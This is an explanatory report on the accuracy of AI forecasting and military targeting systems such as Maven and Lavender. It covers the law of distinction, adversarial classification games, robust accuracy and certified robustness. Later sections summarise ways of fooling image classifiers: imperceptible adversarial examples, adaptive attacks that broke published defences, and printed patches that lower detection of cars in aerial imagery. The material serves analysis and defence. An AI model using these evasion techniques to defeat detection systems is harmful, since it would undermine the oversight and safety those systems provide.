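AI systems have now roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters on public questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Choosing the right bots still mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research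 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate benchmark in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus, the site that runs Wilson's contest, asks only short-term questions, which limits the conclusions. The objection is sound, though the firm has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts, which the Canadian scores left out, among the remaining challenges. Public contests also need questions whose answers become public, while intelligence agencies often want to know things that another government will keep secret for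 years.

Good average calibration can hide errors on important subjects too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched outcomes, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

### Recognising missiles and tanks

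Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described the most quoted failure of a military recogniser. Defense One reported his account in December 2021 under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

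The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence estimate, not a measured success rate. If 25 per cent was the share of its identifications that were correct, a commander who trusted that estimate would strike three wrong targets for every right one.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls such systems *brittle*, meaning they can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Carmakers can fix this by collecting more pictures of pedestrians. An air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly generate artificial images for training.

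The 25 per cent figure is an officer's rounded recollection of one test of an unfielded program, and recognition software has improved a great deal since 2021, so the figure can't be taken as typical. The lasting finding is that the program's confidence scores stayed high when its performance collapsed, so they would have given users no warning.

The best-known figures for Project Maven, which the Pentagon fielded, come from Bloomberg. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of them, soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow. Taken literally, these figures measure recall and leave out false alarms, so someone who called every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent. A fair comparison in snow would also require the soldiers' score in snow.

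More recent public claims about military AI tend to concern speed or the number of users. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's figure for how many people use the system, which doesn't measure how often it is right. ThreatBeat, reposting a Breaking Defense story, describes an Air Force exercise in which human staff wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes. AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked. How much time the tools save depends on how long it takes someone to find the bad plans.

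### Right once and right every time

A tank recogniser or a language model will process thousands of images, so its users need to know how its mistakes are distributed as well as how many it makes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 recent general-purpose models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

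The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one right in four tries | All 16 answers right across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

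If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It does better than this because it repeatedly fails the same few questions. For the same reason, giving it four tries instead of one hardly helps. An analyst who ran an image through this model several times and got the same answer would learn very little about whether it was right. Repeated runs would expose more of the mistakes made by a weaker model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

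Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. These weaknesses matter for software that counts vehicles under trees. More reasoning time helped little with images. Raising one Google model from low to high effort improved its strict score on vision tasks only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

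The test does not give an error rate for intelligence work, because its questions were not military and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model on a trial panel had failed. That selection makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Individual human raters got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four raters could solve. The best models scored higher on a single try. People were most accurate on visual questions, where models were weakest, so a person checking a model's count of vehicles should catch some errors that a second run of the model would miss.

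### Lavender's 90 per cent

The most notorious accuracy figure in this field is difficult to interpret because it is harder to confirm that a person is a militant than that an object is a tank, which someone can usually do by getting closer. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at one point. His sources, who were Israeli intelligence officers, said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved its use for generating targets.

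The 90 per cent figure measures precision, as this report defines it, because the checkers looked at people the system had already flagged. It does not measure how many militants the system missed. If the figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. Given the margin of error for a sample of 300, that number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The sources also said that the length of the list depended on the threshold officers set for counting someone as an operative. Precision normally falls as the threshold is lowered, so a check at one threshold does not establish the precision at another.

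The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Its statement gave no alternative error rate. If analysts did fully check every target, the 90 per cent figure would describe a list of leads, and would be very good for one. But Abraham's sources said the checks lasted seconds. The public record is not enough to establish which account is right. The two accounts differ on what happened after the software flagged someone, which cannot be determined from an accuracy figure for the software alone.

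*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) calls the predictions of Lavender and related systems error-prone and links them to high civilian casualties. It also criticises debates about military AI for not testing systems against a specific, falsifiable claim. "Ninety per cent accurate" isn't yet such a claim, because its meaning depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". A system trained on that data could match its checkers' judgements and still select people who had never fought.

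### Hitting a target and choosing one

Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that military claims of accuracy conflate whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target is someone who may lawfully be attacked. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and kill the wrong person. She concludes that hitting designated targets more precisely cannot resolve the uncertainty about whether they are lawful targets.

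*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) similarly distinguishes precision, in the everyday sense, from accuracy. A fine Swiss watch set three hours slow is precise but gives the wrong time. The paper's example from war is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when precision strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders failed to kill them but killed more than 100 bystanders.

Suchman's distinction matters for ground truth. Testers of a tank detector can label images of tanks whose location they know. In counterterrorism, targets often wear no uniform, and Suchman argues that the United States has relied instead on ethnic and behavioural profiles and on people's associations. The label "militant" then comes from an intelligence file, which may rest on the same phone records or associations that the algorithm uses. In that case, a test measures whether the algorithm agrees with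 the file. This difficulty appears in the SKYNET slides, where the system flagged a journalist who was already on a watch list.

An agency's own activity can make its accuracy record less reliable. Suchman cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who worked with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and found that the targeting process reinforced the unit's existing preference for raids and its narrow view of the province. If such a unit records the people it kills as enemies without further investigation, every strike will be counted as correct.

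A 2019 strike in Syria shows that a correct detection can precede a harmful attack. According to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the friends and cost the labourer his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of vehicle recognition would have counted its output as a success. The US military rejected the labourer's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

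Suchman shows that a good hit rate is no evidence of good target selection, but she doesn't show how often the selection is wrong. That has to come from the records. She goes too far if she means that better sensors and software can never help with selection. A clearer image that reveals children in a car, or shows that a supposed gun is a tool, changes the judgment about who the people are. It helps less when the rule for deciding who counts as a threat is wrong.

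### Distinction and doubt in the law of war

The law of war regulates the choice of target as well as the attack. The main treaty text is the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of *distinction*, which requires parties to a conflict to always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.

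Article 50 of the Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but both accept that distinction binds them as customary law. The rule on doubt has been more controversial. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law required a presumption of civilian status. Since its 2023 revision, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on doubt about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

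None of these texts gives a probability at which doubt ends, so the law, unlike the cost rule, doesn't fix a threshold. But it does restrict how a commander can use one. The presumption protects each person, so a low error rate across a list does not remove a specific reason to doubt one name on it. A flag from a system with an unknown error rate can do little to remove doubt either. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also not the legal test, because an organisation can employ police officers, clerks and civil defence workers who take no part in hostilities. But the duty to do everything feasible can favour algorithms. If a commander has a tool that reliably reveals civilians the crew would otherwise miss, leaving it off is hard to defend.

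### The comparison with unaided humans

Supporters of military AI argue that critics compare it with an observer who never makes mistakes. The real alternative is tired people watching too much video, and they have made terrible errors. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan after misidentifying them as a threat. Suchman uses the case to argue against faith in surveillance, but it also supports her opponents because humans misread the video. Lawfare cites the August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians, including seven children. It argues that the problem in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is the Defense Department's conduct, not whether AI was involved.

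On this view, a machine can be useful even if it is less accurate than a soldier on each image. RAND's model of limited attention supports this even with Maven's 60 per cent recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a tank, the analyst has time to check 100 images, and the software's false alarm rate is 2 per cent. The analyst would recognise about 20 tanks by checking flagged images, over twenty times as many as by picking images at random. The software could also search for ambulances or children instead of tanks, and the benefit would then be strikes avoided.

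This is a strong argument for using software to direct human attention, but a weak one for replacing human judgment, because the soldiers identified tanks much better than the software did in the Bloomberg figures. The calculation also assumes that analysts remain as careful when the software has already marked the image. They may not, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

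The closest thing to a public test of whether Maven has spared civilians concerns Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths.

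Much of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly 1 in 7 (about 9 strikes) to more than 1 in 5 (about 31 strikes). If strikes are independent and the underlying risk did not change, a difference of that size in the share would still arise about a quarter of the time.

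There were other causes too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Lawfare also reports that special operators in Somalia found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it. If so, the software played no part in some of the deaths in the "after" period, and it could not be credited with any improvement either. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures therefore contradict confident claims that Maven made strikes safer, but they do not show that it made them deadlier.

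A fair test would compare similar decisions made with and without the tool, and investigators would then have to find out who was hit. The United States has been cutting the staff who do this work. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had cut staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. The team that assesses civilian casualties for US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, went from ten people to one. The following month, the deputy defence secretary made Maven an official programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

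## Mathematical models of an opponent who adapts

Past performance predicts future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the *stationarity assumption*. Engineers usually train a classifier on one random part of a data set and test it on the rest, so the training and test cases resemble each other. Cases in the field may not resemble either, and an opponent who wants to escape detection has good reason to make them different.

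Retraining can often keep up with gradual changes, such as new types of ship. But in *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that an opponent's changes depend on the classifier itself, so the opponent can adapt again to each new version. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) add that test accuracy is an average and hides errors on rare kinds of input. A classifier can even score 100 per cent while being wrong about inputs that never occur naturally, which an opponent can create.

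### Ships that learn to evade

Suppose a navy's classifier screens 1,000,000 ships, of which 1,000 are hostile. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it misses 100 hostile ships and flags 9,990 harmless ones. If half the hostile ships then learn to evade it entirely, it misses those 500 and 50 of the other 500, for a total of 550.

| | Nobody evades | Half evade | All evade | Flag nothing |
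|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ships missed | 100 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless ships flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 98.95% | 98.90% | 99.90% |

Misses rise from 100 to 550, but accuracy falls only from 98.99 to 98.95 per cent, because the target is so rare that no amount of evasion can change accuracy much. The fall equals the base rate times the rise in the miss rate, 0.001 × 45 percentage points, or 0.045 of a point.

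The navy might not notice the evasion from its own records either. The number of flagged ships falls by about 4 per cent, which an ordinary change in traffic could hide. If inspectors board every flagged ship, confirmed finds drop from 900 to 450, but the same would happen if half the hostile ships had stopped sailing, so the navy could easily mistake the evasion for a success. To tell the two apart, it has to learn of hostile ships in some other way, such as from an informant, and check how many of them the classifier flagged.

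### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy replaces the average case with the worst case near it. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input, *y* its true label and ε the largest change the opponent can make. Then

robust accuracy = Pr[*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*],

where the probability is over cases drawn from the same source as the test data. A case counts as correct only if no permitted change produces a wrong answer. With ε at zero this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, work with its complement, the expected error when the opponent picks the worst permitted change. *Adversarial training* tries to minimise that error by training the classifier on altered inputs.

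The figure means little without a definition of distance. For images, researchers commonly limit either the change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). Neither has an obvious equivalent for a ship that changes its route or its name.

Robust accuracy has the same base-rate problem as ordinary accuracy. If only hostile ships alter anything and all of them can evade detection, the navy's classifier still gets 98.90 per cent of cases right. Under the standard definition, the opponent can alter harmless cases too, which matters if the aim is to swamp analysts with false alarms. A buyer should therefore ask for separate miss and false alarm rates under attack.

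Testers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

### Dalvi's game between a filter and a spammer

A fixed limit such as ε leaves out what opponents want and what they must give up to evade detection. Dalvi and colleagues model classification as a game that includes both. They name counter-terrorism and aerial surveillance among its applications, though they tested the approach on spam.

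The classifier moves first, as if it had no opponent. It is a *naive Bayes* filter, which scores each feature of a message by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and flags messages whose total is above a threshold. The adversary then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth. Finally, the classifier responds to those changes. Each side knows the other's costs and aims, and the adversary also knows the filter's scores but doesn't expect the classifier's final move.

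Suppose a smuggler's ship scores 5 and the navy flags anything above 4. Re-registering the ship would lower the score by 0.6 and cost $20,000. A longer route would lower it by 1.2 and cost $40,000, and leaving the transponder on would lower it by 1.5 and cost $100,000. The longer route is the cheapest way to avoid being flagged, so the smuggler takes it if getting through is worth more than $40,000.

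The navy's best response is to work out which ships, after any disguise, would look like the one it sees. If 60 harmless ships normally have this profile and 40 smugglers would disguise themselves to match it, such a ship has a 40 per cent chance of being hostile. The navy then decides whether to flag it by the usual rule, weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed smuggler. The new classifier is therefore more likely to flag ships that fall just on the safe side of the old threshold and have profiles a smuggler could easily imitate.

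Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, with simulated spammers who could add up to 20 words. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. It also flagged two legitimate messages, which made it slightly less accurate than a filter that flagged nothing. The filter designed to account for the attack missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. When the spammers could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

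These results are close to a best case for the defence, because the simulated spammers' behaviour matched the filter's assumptions exactly. The method treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as probably innocent, because it assumes that any competent spammer would have disguised it. A spammer who changed nothing could therefore get through. In repeated rounds of the word-adding game, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that spammers added came to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

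### Publishing a rule that allows for gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a classifier's designer who anticipates the opponent's response from the start. A player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant then decides whether to change an input to win acceptance. Both know what each change costs. In the basic version, both also know the true labels and how common each kind of input is, while in a more realistic version Jury has only labelled examples. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will change a rejected input if a change costing less than 2 would get it accepted.

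If each state has a price that doesn't depend on how Contestant reached it, Jury's best rule is a threshold on that price, set higher to allow for gaming. (Hardt and colleagues solve a slightly wider class of costs, which they call *separable*.) Suppose a port wants to admit ships whose owners have a paper trail worth more than 5 points, each extra point costs an owner 1, and passing is worth 2. If the port publishes a threshold of 5, every owner with more than 3 points will buy enough paperwork to pass. If it publishes 7, only owners who already have more than 5 will find it worthwhile to pass, so the port admits exactly the ships it wanted.

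The best rule gives no weight to features that cost nothing to change, even if they predicted hostility well in the old data. An agency would do better to rely on features that are expensive to fake, such as a ship's size, rather than the name it broadcasts. If those features don't separate hostile ships from harmless ones, no threshold on them will work well. The higher threshold also forces honest owners with between 5 and 7 points to buy paperwork that proves nothing about them.

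Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little simulated gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. But they also proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even local optima, rules that no small change would improve, can be hard to compute. These proofs concern the hardest cases and don't rule out good approximations in a particular application.

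Keeping the classifier secret may not prevent these problems, because, as Hardt and colleagues argue, information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, reject the assumption that attackers know the classifier perfectly, but they also give efficient methods for reverse-engineering simple linear classifiers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies conditions under which secrecy increases the designer's errors. In the port example, honest owners who didn't know the threshold was 7 might stop at 6 and be turned away. This argument for openness is weaker for a system that detects hostile ships, because harmless ships don't have to do anything for it to work.

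### When the opponent's aims are unknown

A navy rarely knows what a smuggler's cargo is worth or what the smuggler believes about its software. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the game theorists' assumption of shared knowledge untenable in security. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, replace it with *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the defender treats the opponent's aims and beliefs as uncertain quantities. It works as follows:

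1. The defender sets a range of plausible values for what the attacker gains from success, what an attack costs and how likely the attacker thinks detection is.
2. A computer draws many imaginary attackers from these ranges, for example 1,000, and finds the best attack for each.
3. The share of imaginary attackers who would turn input *x* into input *x*′ becomes the estimated probability of that change.
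4. When *x*′ arrives, the defender adds up the probabilities of all the hostile inputs that could have become *x*′, compares the total with the probability of a harmless *x*′, and applies the cost rule.

In Dalvi's game, by contrast, the probability in step 3 is always 0 or 1. If some of the imaginary attackers wouldn't use a disguise, the new method also treats undisguised cases as possible attacks.

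Step 1 contains a regress because the attacker's belief about detection depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after a level or two and use a rough estimate.

The first test used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and simulated attackers who could add one word. The new method's accuracy fell as the defender became less certain about the attacker, but it stayed above 90 per cent, higher than an ordinary filter achieved on unaltered mail. A second test gave the attackers beliefs about detection that differed from the defender's estimate. The game-theoretic solution did about as well as the new method when the estimate was nearly right, but worse when it was badly wrong. The new method's accuracy stayed above 87 per cent throughout.

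That is a fair test of one kind of ignorance, but the defender still has to list the possible attacks, and any attack missing from the list gets a probability of zero. A complete list is impractical even for a filter that checks only 54 words, which faces 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion, possible alterations. Naveiro and colleagues make the calculation manageable by limiting how many words the attacker can add and by sampling.

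### Does accuracy make a classifier easier to manipulate?

*A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that the most accurate classifier is not the least sensitive to manipulation. The classifier in the paper chooses between two classes using only one number, such as a ship's speed, whose distribution in each class is known. It divides the number line into regions and assigns each region to a class. *Sensitivity* is the largest rate at which accuracy changes when an opponent shifts any one parameter of the distributions, such as an average or a spread.

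The theorem shows that sensitivity is still changing at the boundaries that maximise accuracy, so moving them slightly in the right direction reduces sensitivity but also lowers accuracy from its maximum. The proof needs smooth distributions and two technical conditions. One parameter must have a strictly larger effect on accuracy than any other, and the best position of at least one boundary must respond to that parameter. Where the first condition fails, the trade-off can disappear at the accuracy-maximising boundaries, although in the paper's example it returns if sensitivity combines the effects of all the parameters.

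The accuracy curve is flat at its peak, so a small move away from the maximum reduces accuracy very little, while sensitivity falls in proportion to the move. The table shows a numerical example in which the two attacks change the averages and spreads by different amounts.

| | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack 1 | Accuracy, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 0.0334 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
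| Less sensitive classifier | 0.0201 | 77.7% | 69.5% | 69.4% |

The second classifier is 1.25 points less accurate in normal use, but 0.9 points more accurate under the first attack and 1.3 points more accurate under the second. If all errors count equally, it is the better choice only when the opponent attacks more than 58 per cent of the time in the first case, or 49 per cent in the second.

The trade-off applies to a fixed set of data. Al Makdah and colleagues also show that when the two classes are further apart, the best classifier can be both more accurate and less sensitive. A better sensor could therefore improve both, which tuning the software could not do.

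Later theory supports a conflict between accuracy and robustness in some problems but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case where high accuracy comes from averaging many weak clues. Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 independent clues, each with a mean of 0.03 for hostile ships and −0.03 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1. Each clue alone is almost useless, but the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. An opponent who shifts every clue by 0.06, just 6 per cent of its standard deviation, makes the classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore these clues, which lowers its accuracy.

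Morris and colleagues note that earlier proofs of a conflict between robustness and accuracy covered only linear classifiers, which may be too simple to achieve both. For classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape, they prove that the best robust boundary stays close to the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. "Accuracy" in their title refers to this distance, not to the share of cases a classifier gets right.

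Their guarantee for finite data requires between ε^(−1.5*d*) and ε^(−3*d*) examples for inputs with *d* dimensions. With ε at 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is at least 10^15 examples, and an image has thousands of dimensions. That many examples are enough for the proof, but fewer may be enough in practice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that extra unlabelled data can ease the trade-off, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that some theorists doubt the trade-off is inherent.

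The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers is still large in existing models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published from 2018 to 2024, with ordinary models of the same design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The pairs could also differ in their training data and methods, so robustness may not account for the whole gap. An agency buying a robust classifier today should expect to lose some accuracy, but no theorem shows that robust classifiers must always be less accurate.

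### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. *Certified robustness* gives a lower limit by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. *Randomised smoothing* does this even for very large models. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best-known version of its guarantee in 2019.

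The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the opponent's alteration has an ℓ2 size below

*R* = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

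where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes this simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). The proof works because a small alteration only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Neyman and Pearson's result on the best statistical test identifies the classifier for which this slight move would do the most damage, and the formula gives the radius that is safe even then.

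In practice the system has to estimate *p*_A. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/*n* rule gives a *p*_A of at least 99.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The trials here are independent because the engineer generates the noise. With σ at 0.5 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the guaranteed radius is about 1.37. More noise can extend the radius, but it also obscures the image and makes the classifier less accurate.

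A radius of 1.37 is small. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single colour pixel from black to white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73. A change of 1.37 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image alters each value by less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that certificates are often conservative, so the classifier may well withstand bigger changes.

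The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same when the input changes slightly, even if that answer is wrong, such as when it mistakes a launcher for a lorry. To get a lower bound on robust accuracy, testers must count only the cases that are both correct and certified, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the test. A net over a launcher, a new paint scheme or a different viewing angle changes the input far more than the certificate allows. If an opponent corrupted the training data, the system could also give a certified wrong answer whenever the opponent's trigger appears.

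### Limits, incentives and real opponents

The models are most useful for ruling out defenses that can't work and for showing what an opponent has reason to do. No threshold will make a classifier reliable if its features cost nothing to fake, and a smuggler who gains $30,000 from getting through won't pay $40,000 to evade detection. A defender can compare the opponent's costs and gains without knowing every possible attack, by relying on features that would cost more to fake than success is worth.

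But these models need someone to supply their inputs, such as the $30,000 and the $40,000. The researchers also chose to let Dalvi's spammers add up to 20 words and Naveiro's only one. Real opponents may be less capable than the models assume, since Dalvi and colleagues expect them often to act suboptimally, or they may find a method that the models don't include. Biggio and colleagues accept that designers can't predict the number or kind of attacks, and recommend a series of what-if tests, each specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Such tests show how much damage a given attacker could do, but not how likely that attacker is to appear. In the ship example, the classifier will miss about 550 hostile ships if half of them evade, but that share is invented, and only evidence about actual crews could show whether the true one is nearer 5 per cent or 95.

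## Experiments on image recognition

How often a hostile truck or ship escapes detection depends partly on how effective its disguise is against the detection software. Experiments can measure that effectiveness for a particular disguise and detector.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an *adversarial example*. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the weakness comes from the way networks add up many weak clues. They also showed how to compute the changes quickly using the *gradient*, which shows how altering each pixel affects the network's error. Many early defences worked only because they made the gradient hard to compute. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences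 and found that seven relied on this. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

An opponent who cannot access the image file can still alter the scene being photographed, so much of the work on overhead imagery uses the *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted to disrupt image-recognition software. Patches are often garish, and an analyst viewing the image would probably notice one, so they are most dangerous when software decides which images the analyst sees.

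### Printed patches on and around cars

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first tests of printed patches photographed from above. Earlier studies of overhead imagery had only inserted patches into the images by computer. The researchers attacked a car detector, examined how lighting, weather and seasons affected the attack, and concluded that the threat was realistic.

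*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared results on screen with results in the field. The detector was YOLOv3, an older but widely used model, with extra training on overhead pictures of cars. The attacker knew everything about the detector and designed the patches to lower its confidence that a car was present.

The main measure of detection in these studies is *average precision*, which summarises a detector's precision across all thresholds. It reaches 100 per cent if the detector finds every car and ranks them all above any false alarm. The table shows Woo and Lee's results on screen, including those for a control patch with a random pattern.

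| Position of the patch | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Strips around the car | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Strips on two sides | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

The field data consist of 7,351 video frames of three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and by a drone 60 metres above a car park. Woo and Lee credit their table of field results to Du and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe the same field trial.

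The field results are ratios of the detector's average confidence with the patch to its average confidence without it. On the street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34. In the car park, the ratios were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. If the average confidence without a patch was 0.9, a ratio of 0.25 would mean an average of about 0.23 with the patch, well below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.75 would mean an average of about 0.68. The ratios do not measure how many frames the detector missed the car in.

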